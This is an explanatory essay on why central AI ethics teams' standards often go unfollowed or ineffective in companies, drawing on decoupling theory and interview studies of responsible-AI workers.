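# Why central AI ethics teams may produce standards that practice quietly ignores

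## What does a central AI ethics team do, and where can its standards fail?

A central AI ethics team, or responsible-AI team, is a company-wide group that writes, advises on or reviews rules for building artificial intelligence responsibly. Engineers and managers elsewhere in the company own and build the products, and they decide most of what goes into a release. Here, "standard" means any of the team's rules, whether it is a written requirement, a review, a checklist or a duty to document something. "Practice" means what product teams do in their ordinary work, whether or not it follows the standard.

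### How the teams arose

Large technology companies began hiring ethics staff after a run of scandals that started around 2016. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) trace the hiring to revelations about the role of the data firm Cambridge Analytica in that year's US presidential election, racially skewed error rates in facial recognition, and tools for battlefields and immigration enforcement. They interviewed 17 people, most of whom held formal responsibility for ethics at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Nearly all named outside pressure as a main reason their job existed, and one said that ethics never earns a company money but can save it a lot.

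Legal, policy, research, content moderation and product design all had some claim to the new ethics job, and the people Metcalf and colleagues spoke to were unsure which executive they should report to. Many companies gave the work to whoever already handled personal data. Using data gathered between 2017 and 2019, Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Management Structures and Functions* that this happened "more by default than by design". In their survey, almost 90% of companies had a chief privacy officer, 17% had a data ethics officer, and 33% sent ethical concerns to a formal committee. The last two figures are probably higher than for industry as a whole, since companies that cared about the subject were more likely to respond.

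Specialist jobs have since become more common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. The earlier studies mostly describe lone advocates who improvised. Those from 2023 onwards describe dedicated ethics specialists, policy analysts and engineers, along with mandatory checklists and internal audits. The trend is probably real, but the evidence is mostly testimony. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which runs one of the largest programmes of this kind.

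### What the teams produce

Most programmes start from principles, short public statements in favour of things like fairness and transparency. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, cite an inventory of 84 sets of principles and observe that they broadly agree with one another but leave it very unclear how to put them into practice. An engineer cannot build a system from the word "fairness" alone, so the central team writes more specific requirements. Microsoft did so in 2019, with the first version of its Responsible AI Standard.

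Some of these requirements call for paperwork. In an impact assessment, a product team describes its system, who it might harm, and what the team plans to do about that. A model card is a short public or internal document on what a model is for and how well it performs. Other requirements call for measurement. Engineers can use software toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 to compare a model's results across groups of people. Deng and colleagues found that few practitioners knew of such toolkits before 2022, and that many now use them in daily work.

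The last product is the launch review. Where a company makes the review compulsory it acts as a launch gate, a check that a product must pass before release. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an account of how the company's own IT division works, goes through the procedure:

- During design, the engineering team registers the new system in an internal portal and names the colleague who will review it. Some answers, such as a plan to publish the tool outside the company, trigger extra requirements.
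- Before release, the team files a longer assessment covering the data the system will use, the harms it might cause and the steps taken against them.
- If the system has a sensitive use or includes generative AI, specialists from the central Office of Responsible AI, security, privacy and other teams examine the file.

This is the company's description of its own process, so it is better evidence of who is supposed to take part than of how closely anyone looks. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or close to seven a day, which is too many for a small office to study from scratch. Employees instead answer a few factual questions, and software routes them to the requirements that fit the level of risk. A separate group took on more than 450 "sensitive use" cases in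 the same period, where a system could affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights.

### Who else decides

The ethics team is one of several groups that influence a release. Engineers know the model and would have to make any changes to it. Lawyers and privacy staff judge whether the product is legal. Executives set launch dates. The product manager, who sets a product's priorities and timetable and allocates its team's time, often has the most influence day to day. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current and former ethics workers. Interviewees repeatedly said that product managers held power because they control the people, money and time that a fairness test needs. Some companies give a reviewing body stop authority, the formal power to delay or block a release,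 but the ethics workers in that study generally had to rely on persuasion.

How close the ethics specialists sit to these people varies. Companies use three arrangements:

- **A central team** works apart from the product groups, which send their plans to it. VentureBeat, which interviewed several founders of ethics teams in 2021, described an office of this type at Sony's headquarters. It assessed products across the company from information that business units had to submit, and its head said that the process began before anyone wrote code.
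- **Embedded staff** are ethics specialists who work inside a product team instead of in the central team, and who can see design choices as the team makes them.
- **A central team with representatives in product groups** combines the two. The office writes the rules, and people out in the divisions help colleagues apply them.

Microsoft uses the combined form. A council under its president and its chief technology officer oversees the programme, vice-presidents answer for their divisions, and "champions" in the product groups advise and review. Champions can have other jobs. One whom Microsoft quotes is also a senior product manager, which puts the reviewer close to both the work and its deadlines. Companies do not always fit one type. Salesforce had a central ethics office in which some staff worked closely with particular product lines, and in 2021 it moved the whole office into its product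 organisation. Practitioners disagree about which arrangement works best.

### Social harm and catastrophic risk

Most of these teams deal with fairness and social harm, such as a hiring tool that marks down women or a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice. Developers of the most capable models also have people who work on catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The rules for these two kinds of risk are usually in separate documents. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes content safety policies on subjects like child safety and medical information, and a separate Frontier Safety Framework that sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks if the company took no precautions. Microsoft also has both a Responsible AI Standard and a Frontier Governance Framework, but it has rewritten the Standard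 so that teams building frontier models face the same requirements whichever document they use.

The two kinds of work require different expertise and enter the company's release process at different points. A rule about catastrophic risk applies to a handful of powerful models, while a fairness rule may apply to hundreds of features built on top of them. At Google, a forum within Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves model releases, while applications go through other reviews. Both kinds of work can still face the same organisational difficulty, because the people who set limits on dangerous capabilities also rely on colleagues with launch dates to respect those limits.

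### From a rule to less harm

For a standard to do any good, four things have to happen in order:

1. The company writes a rule.
2. A product team follows it.
3. The product changes.
4. Harm falls.

The sequence can break after any of the first three steps. Decoupling is sociologists' term for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal rules and what it does or achieves. Ali and colleagues use two forms of decoupling described by the organisation theorists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, and together the two forms cover all three breaks.

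If the rule exists but daily work does not follow it, the break is between steps 1 and 2 and is called policy-practice decoupling. Deng and colleagues report a clear case from finance, human resources and healthcare, where companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it. This break can be hard to see from outside, because a team may display conformity, for example by filling in a form, without changing its underlying work. This is called ceremonial compliance.

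The other form is means-ends decoupling, in which people follow the rule but it doesn't produce the intended result. It can occur at either of the two later breaks. Between steps 2 and 3, the cause is often poor timing. The ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study said that product teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before deploying it, when a major change would mean missing the launch date. Between steps 3 and 4, the team changes the product, but the change doesn't help. In one study reviewed by Deng and colleagues, researchers watched practitioners try to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex. This is a poor remedy because other data, such as occupation or first name, can carry much of the same information.

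However, a team that tests its product properly and finds nothing wrong has no reason to change it, so a missing change is not always a break. This makes the later steps much harder to score than the earlier ones.

### An invented example: 200 launches

The company and all its figures are invented. It launches 200 products a year, and its central team has one rule, that each product's error rate must be tested separately for each main group of users. A speech-recognition feature might mishear 4% of words from one group and 9% from another, an error gap of five percentage points. At the end of the year, the company could count any of the following.

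| What the company counts | Launches | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The team filed the form | 180 | 90% |
| The team ran the test while the design could still change | 60 | 30% |
| The team altered the product | 15 | 7.5% |
| The product then showed a smaller error gap | 6 | 3% |

The company can truthfully report 90% compliance, while the rule improved 3% of launches.

The 180 forms show that most teams know about the rule, and they give the central office a record it could audit later. But 120 of those forms came from teams that ran no test in time to use the result. Some of these teams may have tested in the last week before launch, which technically complies because the rule sets no date. Others may have copied last year's numbers, and their forms could look identical. Published counts of reviews at real companies, such as Microsoft's figure of nearly 2,500, have the same limitation.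 They show that products reached the review process, but not how many products changed.

The 60 timely tests are the first figure in the table that measures work rather than paperwork. They are unlikely to be a fair sample of all 200 launches, because teams that test early may be more careful or have looser deadlines.

The table shows that 15 of the 60 tested products were altered, but not how many needed a change, so 15 may not be a poor result. If 40 of the tests found no gap worth fixing, then 20 products needed work and 15 of them got it, a respectable 75%. If 55 tests found a serious gap, the same 15 alterations come to only 27%, and 40 teams saw a problem and launched anyway.

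The kinder assumption also changes where the standards mostly fail. If a third of the tested products had a gap worth fixing, and the untested ones were similar, then about 47 of the 140 were released with a gap that nobody had looked for in time. Most of the damage would then occur between steps 1 and 2, among the teams that never ran a useful test, and pressing the 60 conscientious teams to make more changes would do little to reduce it.

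The six smaller gaps come closest to what the rule was meant to achieve, but they don't measure harm. A team can narrow a gap by making the product worse for the group it used to serve well. For example, if the speech feature now mishears 8% of words from the first group and 9% from the second, the gap has shrunk by four points and nobody is better off. The count also doesn't reflect how many customers use each product. The six launches could all be minor features, or they could include the product that most of the company's customers use. Teams altered nine other products without narrowing the gap, and it is unclear from the count whether they chose the wrong fix or faced a problem that nobody yet knew how to solve.

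Even 3% may misstate the rule's effect. The figure is too high if some of the six teams would have fixed the problem without the rule. It is too low if some teams, knowing that a test was coming, collected speech from a wider range of people at the start and so had no gap to find. The table also omits any team that dropped a bad product after an early test, because the company counted only launches.

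## Why do organisations adopt rules they do not follow?

In the invented company, 120 product teams filed the fairness form without running a test in time to use the result. Sociologists have an explanation that doesn't rely on laziness or bad faith and starts from the idea that a rule can be useful to an organisation even if nobody follows it. They developed it largely by studying schools and hospitals, decades before any company had an AI ethics team.

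### Rules as a source of legitimacy

The explanation comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), a theoretical article that argues for six propositions and suggests ways to test them but presents no new data. Meyer and Rowan separate an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, posts, official goals and policies, from what its staff do each day. Researchers had kept finding organisations where staff broke the rules and managers never carried out decisions. This meant that efficient coordination, the reason earlier theorists had assumed, could not fully explain why formal structures exist.

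Meyer and Rowan start with what outsiders expect of an organisation. They use the word "myths" for shared beliefs about what a properly run organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme, though a myth in their sense can be true. People take these structures for granted as the right means to an end, without checking whether they work in a particular case. A No Smoking sign helps protect a building's owner from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. An economic forecast can reassure investors even if nobody reads it, and if a plan fails, managers can point to the forecast as proof that they were careful.

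Meyer and Rowan's proposition 3 is that organisations gain legitimacy and resources, and are more likely to survive, when they build the expected elements into their formal structure. Legitimacy is the acceptance by outsiders and staff that an organisation is acting properly, and it brings money and support. Courts, insurers and employees may treat an organisation that leaves these elements out as negligent. A responsible-AI office fits this account well. Most of the ethics staff whom Metcalf and colleagues interviewed named outside pressure as a main reason for their job, and a large company without such an office would struggle to answer a legislator who asked who was in charge of the subject.

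The structures that outsiders expect can conflict with daily work. They take time and money without adding to output. Outsiders also state their expectations in general terms, so a sensible rule can fit a particular job badly. And different outsiders expect incompatible things. In AI, for example, a privacy rule may require a team to collect as little personal data as possible, while a fairness test requires it to know its users' sex or race.

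Meyer and Rowan argue that when the expected rules do not fit an organisation's work, it usually finds it easier to keep the formal structure and let the work depart from it. Refusing the rules would lose the support that comes with them, openly admitting that they do not fit would destroy their value, and promising reform would concede that the present arrangement is unsatisfactory. Proposition 4 is that organisations which depend on outside expectations decouple their structures from their activities, because trying to enforce the rules would expose the conflicts and reduce their legitimacy. They do so by leaving decisions to professionals, stating goals vaguely and counting activity instead of results. A hospital, for instance, reports how many patients it treated and pays less attention to how many it cured.

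### Good faith and the avoidance of inspection

Such an organisation can still run smoothly, because people in it work by what Meyer and Rowan call the "logic of confidence". Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly, and nobody checks too closely. Meyer and Rowan propose that the more an organisation's structure comes from outside expectations, the more elaborately it displays confidence, satisfaction and good faith, both to its own staff and to the public (Proposition 5).

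Proposition 6 is that these organisations try to minimise inspection and evaluation, by their own managers and by outsiders. An inspection implies that somebody may not be doing their job, which hurts morale, and it may put on record a gap that everyone could previously overlook. Outsiders such as accrediting bodies and government agencies often accept credentials at face value because this makes for a steadier relationship than checking the work.

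Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence is "in no way fraudulent". Committed staff try hard to make things work behind the scenes, often in ways the official procedures do not cover, and trusting them may be the best way to get that effort. The article takes no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse than others. In an ethics review, a test can therefore be skipped without anyone lying. The reviewer accepts the form because she trusts the engineer, who thinks she would have asked if anything important were missing.

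Rule-makers may not want organisations to take their rules seriously, although theorists usually assume they do. Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen argue in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* that policymakers often promote rituals on the tacit understanding that nobody will take them at face value. This could describe some of the executives who approve AI ethics rules, but it does not sound like the ethics workers who complain in interviews that colleagues ignore them.

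### Why companies end up with similar rules

Organisations also copy these structures from one another. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), ask why organisations in the same field come to look alike. Their answer is that the state and the professions have replaced market competition as the main force behind bureaucracy. Managers who each make reasonable changes to their own organisation end up making the whole field more uniform. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a handbook review of the research that followed, summarise the three processes that DiMaggio and Powell describe:

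- **Coercion** comes from governments and from anyone else an organisation depends on, such as a large customer that only buys from certified suppliers.
- **Imitation** is most common under uncertainty, when managers copy organisations that seem successful or influential.
- **Professional norms** spread because people with the same training bring the same idea of proper practice to each employer.

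All three are easy to imagine in AI. A bank can demand an impact assessment from a software vendor. A smaller company that is unsure what "responsible AI" involves can copy the headings of a larger rival's standard, and specialists who change jobs can introduce model cards at their new employer. Rules can spread in these ways without evidence that they reduce harm. The broad agreement among published AI principles looks like a product of these processes, although companies might also agree because they thought sensibly about the same problem.

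The evidence that organisations grow more similar is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that most researchers assumed this similarity, few tested it, and those who did disagreed about what should become similar. A study of British public organisations found a lot of similarity when it measured whether they complied with outside pressure, but much less when it measured whether they converged on a common practice. A study of American schools found more similarity at higher levels of administration than closer to the classroom. Both results are what one would expect if organisations adopt similar rules at the top and go on working differently underneath. Two AI companies with nearly identical standards may therefore test their products very differently.

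### From unused rules to rules that do not work

Policy-practice decoupling, or ignoring the rule, is easiest to keep up when nobody checks. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that organisations now face much more scrutiny. Growing demands for accountability and transparency, on subjects from the natural environment to staff morale, put pressure on them to do what their policies say. Bromley and Powell think means-ends decoupling, or obeying a rule that does not work, has become the more common and more serious problem.

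Organisations may adopt rules they do not follow partly because compliance is much easier to check than results. An auditor can check in an afternoon whether every launch has a signed impact assessment. To tell whether the assessments prevented any harm, the auditor would have to know what would have happened without them. A company under scrutiny will therefore make sure the assessments exist.

Bromley and Powell expect that when organisations monitor activities whose results are unclear, their internal structures become more complicated, reform never ends, and resources shift away from core goals. In an AI company, this might mean another layer of reviewers, a new version of the review form each year, and engineers who spend time on documentation that they could have spent on testing.

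Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to using "decoupling" for both gaps. The policy-practice gap, they argue, is about legitimacy, and outsiders can act on it by withdrawing their good faith and imposing penalties. The means-ends gap is a technical problem of tools that do not work, and the remedy is better design and measurement. Much of their objection is about keeping a theoretical tradition pure, but the distinction is also useful in practice. An audit could stop a company from skipping its fairness tests, but it would do little if those tests measure the wrong thing.

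### How strict rules can defeat their purpose

An audit could even make the second company worse. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that there is a trade-off between getting people to comply with a standard and achieving its purpose. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade. Some studies of these standards found benefits, while others found small effects, no effect, or harm.

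Wijen's argument applies to fields he calls opaque, where observers struggle to see what participants do, link causes with effects and measure results. A field becomes opaque when many causes interact, when participants work in many different ways, and when they can hide what they do. Loose standards work badly in such fields because some participants do not know which problems matter, some do not know how to comply, and some realise that they can cheat. The people who run the standard respond with concrete and uniform rules, rewards and penalties, and training in a single set of "best practices", and these measures raise compliance.

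Strict rules also make a standard worse at handling the complications that made the field opaque. Fairtrade's ban on child labour is clear, and an inspector can check it anywhere. But many small farmers told critics of Fairtrade that enforcing the ban risked cutting their families' income and their children's chances of going to school. Wijen suggests that in a very poor region it might be better to limit children's hours and tasks and require the employer to provide some schooling. This rule would probably be harder to enforce, since an inspector would have to count hours and judge the quality of lessons. Strict rules also prevent people from trying local solutions that the rule-makers never thought of.

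The trade-off matters much less where results are easy to see. In athletics, as Wijen notes, strict drug testing need not interfere with fair competition.

AI fairness is opaque by all of his criteria. Harm depends on the model, the product built around it and the people who use it. Products also vary widely, and outsiders rarely see internal tests. Suppose a central team requires every product team to compare error rates across groups of users, using the same method. The rule suits speech recognition, where each transcribed word is either right or wrong. It suits a health chatbot much less well, because many questions have no single correct answer and the company may not know who is asking. The chatbot's team could still comply by giving the model a multiple-choice medical quiz and changing the patient's sex in each question. The chatbot would then pass or fail on a test that measures little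 of what happens in real conversations. If the central team instead let each product team choose its own method, a careful team would probably pick a better test, but a hurried one could pick a test it expected to pass.

Wijen doesn't think anyone can remove the trade-off, but he proposes ways to reduce it. Rule-writers can think through a rule's side effects before they finalise it. They can select and train participants who share the goal and so need fewer detailed instructions. They can also keep a short core of universal rules and add "niche" versions for different settings. An AI company might require every team to test before the design is final, but set different tests for speech, lending and chat. Wijen's argument is theoretical, with scattered examples and no estimate of how large the trade-off is.

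Haack and Schoeneborn also think it is too static. When critics expose a gap between a company's policy and its conduct, managers often respond with a public promise, and others can then hold them to it. Managers become "morally entrapped", and practice may slowly move closer to the policy. If so, a rule that is ignored at first can later be followed. Boxenbaum and Jonsson suggest this happened when American employers responded to equal-employment laws.

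### Deliberate and accidental gaps

In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) collected evidence on whether managers intend the gap between policy and practice. They studied how 17 multinational companies in seven industries carried out their policies on corporate social responsibility, meaning a company's social and environmental commitments beyond what the law requires. Between late 2005 and early 2007 they held 359 interviews, 169 with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and unions. They grouped the companies by industry into pairs and threes, each with at least one company that followed its policies consistently and at least one that did not.

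All 17 companies had published ethics codes and reported on their social and environmental performance. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary set of commitments on responsible business. The one that had not was among the companies that did most to put their policies into practice. An outsider judging by formal commitments alone would have had almost no way to tell these companies from the rest.

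Crilly and colleagues rated the companies on four conditions:

- how easily a company could hide a failure to follow its policy
- how far outsiders agreed about what companies in the industry owed society
- whether its managers saw social responsibility as a business opportunity or mainly as a way to reduce risk
- how far its managers agreed about the company's responsibilities

They then looked for combinations of conditions that went with following the policy or failing to.

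In three companies, the gap between rules and practice looked deliberate. The companies could hide it, and their managers saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk and disagreed about what it required. An executive at one of them, an energy company, summed up its approach as "I do things well and I tell them even better". At all three, the unit in charge of social responsibility was part of communications or corporate relations.

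At three other companies, top managers do not seem to have planned the gap between policy and practice. Outsiders wanted different things from these companies, their managers disagreed with one another, and the heads of regions and business units decided much for themselves. The gaps appeared even though outsiders could see them fairly easily. At one technology company, a campaigner who had visited its factories in China found that headquarters staff did not know enough about conditions there. Crilly and colleagues call this pattern "muddling through". Head office may mean what it says, while local managers interpret the policy in their own way or never learn how to apply it.

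The companies that did follow their policies fell into two groups. In industries where outsiders found it hard to check on companies, some managers put the policy into practice because they saw a commercial reason to earn trust. In other companies, managers agreed on what the company owed society, even though outsiders did not. Their responsible units worked closely with the main business functions. One company had a council that brought the two together and paid for its programmes from a central budget.

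The sample is small, and the design can't show what caused what. By the study's own measure, the two combinations linked to decoupling covered a little over half of the decoupling. Managers who agreed with each other did not always commit to much. At one mining or extraction company, they agreed on a narrow view of its responsibilities and spent little on them.

The three technology companies in the study faced unusually well-informed outsiders who disagreed sharply about what the companies should do. AI companies today face at least as much disagreement, since customers, regulators, civil-rights groups and people worried about catastrophic risk ask for different things. But outsiders are less able to check what AI companies do, because anyone can try a released chatbot but hardly anyone outside the company can see which tests its developers ran beforehand. This leaves room for both kinds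 of gap between rules and practice. A manager may skip a fairness test because they expect never to be caught or because they never understood the rule, and the missing test result would look the same in either case.

### Which AI standards should hold?

An AI company seems at first a poor fit for a theory developed on schools. Meyer and Rowan place organisations along a continuum. At one end, buyers can judge the output, and survival depends on efficiency. At the other end are organisations like schools, whose output is hard to judge and whose survival depends on confidence. Carmakers are closer to the first end because customers and governments can inspect each car. An AI company's main output can be judged in a similar way. Engineers score each model on standard tests and track its speed and cost, and customers who dislike it can switch to a rival.

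But Meyer and Rowan observe that companies in highly competitive markets contain units whose contribution nobody can measure. Companies keep these units because it is conventional to have them. A central ethics team is such a unit, since much of its success is harm that never happened. The theory therefore applies to the ethics standard even if it does not apply to the company as a whole.

When a company measures its other work closely, that may make decoupling more likely. A product manager can quantify the effect of a two-week delay, while the ethics reviewer usually can't say how much harm the delay would prevent. If both want the same engineer's time, the product manager's case looks stronger.

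The same habit of measurement can help a standard if engineers can turn it into a number. AI companies already run automatic tests before a release, and engineers are used to fixing whatever fails. A requirement tested this way can become part of normal work, so nobody needs to make a moral argument for it at each launch.

Proposition 6, on avoiding inspection, fits only partly. Outside researchers test released products whether or not the developer wants them to, and Microsoft publishes the number of its reviews. That number, like the hospital's count of patients treated, measures activity rather than results. But an honest company that could not measure harm might publish the same figure, so it doesn't prove avoidance.

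Together, these arguments imply that whether people follow a standard depends on whether a reviewer can check compliance, whether anyone can measure the result, how much the standard burdens the launch, and whether managers agree on what it requires. The table applies the first three factors to some typical standards. Its predictions are inferences, since Meyer and Rowan, Wijen and the others were not writing about AI.

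| Standard | Can a reviewer check compliance? | Can anyone measure the result? | Cost to the launch | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general principle, such as "our products must be fair" | No | No | None, because it requires nothing definite | Everyone endorses it and work goes on as before |
| File an impact assessment | Yes, but mainly that the file exists | Rarely | Hours or days | Teams file it, often after making the main decisions |
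| Run the same fairness test on every product | Yes | Partly | Days or weeks | Teams comply if someone checks, but the test misses harms in products it does not suit |
| Block a clearly defined output, such as a stored credit card number | Yes | Yes | Low once automated | The standard holds |
| Redesign or drop a product that a reviewer thinks is harmful | Yes | Rarely | High | Teams resist or bargain unless the reviewer has stop authority |

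Rules about catastrophic risk combine features of several rows. A developer can test its few most powerful models for dangerous capabilities, and a colleague can check that it did, so the theory predicts that the tests will usually happen. Acting on a bad result is much more expensive, because it could delay the company's most important product, and it would be very hard to show afterwards that the delay had prevented a catastrophe. The developer is therefore more likely to ignore the rules when deciding how to respond to a test than when running it.

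Agreement among managers could make any of the gloomier predictions wrong. Some companies in Crilly and colleagues' study followed costly policies without a clear commercial reason, because their managers regarded the policies as part of how the company worked. An AI company whose managers agree in the same way might keep to a vague or expensive standard despite the table's prediction.

How likely people are to follow a standard can also change over time. Meyer and Rowan stress that an organisation's place on their continuum can shift because people decide what counts as its output and how to judge it. They say American schools once provided specific training that others judged strictly, and later moved to vaguer services judged by certificates. An AI standard could move in either direction. If researchers find a reliable way to measure how often a chatbot flatters its users, a loose principle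 about honesty can become a release test. If a company replaces a limit on error gaps with a commitment to "inclusive experiences", its reviewers can no longer show that a product has failed.

The best way to test these predictions would be to compare several standards inside one company, where the executives and the culture are the same. Product teams should follow measurable, easy requirements more often than vague or burdensome ones. If they follow or ignore all the standards equally, then measurability and burden matter less than the theory implies, and the cause is more likely to be something company-wide, such as what the executives want.

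## What do AI ethics workers say happens to their recommendations?

Outsiders can rarely watch a company decide what to do with an ethics recommendation, so most of the evidence comes from interviews with ethics workers. The earliest main studies, by Metcalf and colleagues and by Rakova and colleagues, date from when many companies had just begun hiring for this work. Ali and colleagues later asked people from more established programmes what got in their way. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked whether the new procedures ethics workers set up had changed any products.

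| Study | Interviews | When | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Published 2019 | Mostly people responsible for ethics at large companies with offices in California |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | Late 2019 | People at 19 organisations, 11 of whom did their ethics work as volunteers on top of another job |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Published 2023 | 21 current or former responsible-AI workers and four other people in machine learning |
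| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 | February to July 2023 | Engineers, researchers, managers and others doing ethics work at eight companies |

The four studies include 94 interviews in total. Because the interviewees are anonymous, nobody can tell how many companies or people appear in more than one study.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused, some citing non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could bias the results in either direction. People who left a company in frustration may be more willing to talk than those whose reviews run smoothly, but the people with the worst stories may have signed the strictest agreements. So although the interviews are good evidence of what can happen to a recommendation, they are poor evidence of how often each outcome occurs.

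### Persuasion instead of authority

Engineers and product managers were mostly friendly to the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study, and told them they were happy to help. The difficulty started when a recommendation needed time or money, or would delay a release. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch, because executives had nothing to gain by doing so.

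Without that backing, the workers became what Ali and colleagues call ethics entrepreneurs, people who lack formal authority and have to win changes through persuasion and alliances. One of them, whom the researchers call Dave, used to find out who on a product team had the most influence before he presented any results. He then worked with the team's manager and an engineer to get the right people to attend. Another, Ayesha, described trying to contact engineers often enough to make progress without annoying them.

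When ethics workers have to rely on persuasion, one team may fix a problem that another ignores. Ethics workers put more effort into teams that cared and sometimes gave up on those that didn't. Ahlawat and colleagues similarly heard that the product teams that let ethics staff in were often those with a personal interest in fairness and some time to spare. One interviewee had belonged to an ethics team with its own product managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find products to work on. A central team in this position may know least about the products whose makers are least interested in ethics, which could include some of the riskiest.

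The work was even less formal in 2019, when more than half of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed worked on their own rather than in a team. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be released. Most organisations acted only under pressure from the press or regulators, and some practitioners used this to their advantage by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

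Metcalf and colleagues trace much of the resistance to three beliefs that are common in the technology industry:

- **Meritocracy** is the belief that successful engineers are talented enough to judge any problem, including an ethical one. It leaves them free to dismiss a possible harm as technically unrealistic.
- **Technological solutionism** is the belief that every problem has a technical fix. It favours recommendations that can become a toolkit or a checklist.
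- **Market fundamentalism** is the belief that the market rewards the best solutions. In practice, ethics workers felt that they could ask only for what would not hurt profits, and one executive worried that a company that restrained itself would lose out to its rivals.

Ethics workers held some of these beliefs themselves, or at least accommodated them. A senior research leader said a review had to add value for product teams, or else "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

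### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ali and colleagues found three practical obstacles that go with such beliefs. The most obvious was the launch date. Executives wanted frequent new products, partly to beat investors' expectations, and product teams often said they had no time for changes. Ethics workers sometimes asked for a delay and the manager in charge refused, according to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article by the university institute that helped fund the study.

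Deadlines also affect what ethics workers recommend. Ahlawat and colleagues report that product teams typically plan between two weeks and three months ahead, while an ethics project such as building a new dataset can take much longer. One engineer on an ethics team had noticed that product teams nearly always thought about ethics at the very end, so the engineer focused on fixes that a team could still apply at that stage and spent less time recommending better ones, such as collecting new data. This change would look like an improvement to a company that counted how many recommendations its product teams accepted.

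Metrics were another obstacle, because companies set headline targets, such as revenue or monthly users, and employees' promotions depend on them. Some product teams assumed that making a model fairer would make it less accurate. Dave often heard this worry but said he had not seen it happen. James, an intern at a company that made its money from keeping users engaged, had the job of finding proof that slowing some activity on the platform would cost less than letting it continue. He saw none while he was there, so the company kept its usual priorities.

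James's company put the burden of proof on the people who wanted the change. Nobody seems to have asked the product team to prove that its existing design was harmless.

Metrics did not always help either. Engineers who ran a fairness toolkit would ask what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and the ethics worker often had no answer because neither the law nor research supplied one. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones. Staff on product teams had to express their ethics work in clicks, new users or the share of customers who left, even though these figures could completely fail to reflect the work's purpose.

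The third obstacle was frequent reorganisation. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out what colleagues had already tried. Reorganisations do particular damage to people who rely on personal relationships. If an ethics worker spends months winning over a product manager who then moves to another division, the worker has to start again with a stranger. A written requirement would be more likely to stay in force after the move.

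### The risk to the person who objects

Ethics workers also feared for their own careers. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said it was risky to call loudly for a product to slow down, because the normal process didn't provide for it. Dave had started his previous company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without protection. He thought ethics workers were often too junior to be responsible for telling a team to cancel a product.

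Speaking up seemed riskier for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, who is Black, said that the people most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination themselves. She felt obliged to speak up when she saw something terrible happening, and she had to be diplomatic even when the response was hostile. Several interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines, as a warning. The sample is too small to measure how much greater the risk is, but the interviewees' accounts agree.

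Rakova and colleagues noticed that some people's tone of voice changed when the conversation turned to accountability or ethical tensions, and a few described stress. This matters for recommendations because someone who expects to be punished for an objection may not raise it, and then neither researchers nor the company can count it.

### Setting up a process and changing a product

Ahlawat and colleagues distinguish between an ethics team getting its company to adopt a process (such as a review, a document or a tool that many teams use) and getting a product team to build something differently. Many of the people they interviewed had made progress with processes but had much more trouble changing products.

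A process usually began as an experiment. The ethics team would design a measurement for one product, test it there, and then turn it into a tool for the whole company. At one company, the release review was voluntary at first, and ethics staff had to ask teams to take part. By the time executives made it compulsory, the ethics team had worked out how to run it. Some teams had to begin by finding out which models their company used, because the records were incomplete and the original developers had left.

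The interviewees could describe this work at length, but many admitted that they did not know much about what product teams eventually decided. Ahlawat and colleagues cite 12 of their 26 interviewees on this point. This seriously limits all the studies based on ethics workers' testimony. Someone who submits a report and hears nothing may assume that colleagues ignored it, when they made the change later. Ethics workers may also believe that a team made a fix it had promised but quietly dropped.

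At one company, the ethics team had a fairness metric added to the software that runs A/B tests, which give a change to a random group of users and compare them with users who have the old version. Engineers would then see the metric next to the business results. An engineer involved in the project said that getting the metric included was one thing, and "having people take action on it is another". Suppose that a new way of ranking posts makes people spend 2% more time on the platform but gives speakers of one language worse recommendations. The engineer testing it would see both results, but she could still launch the change, and her targets may depend only on time spent.

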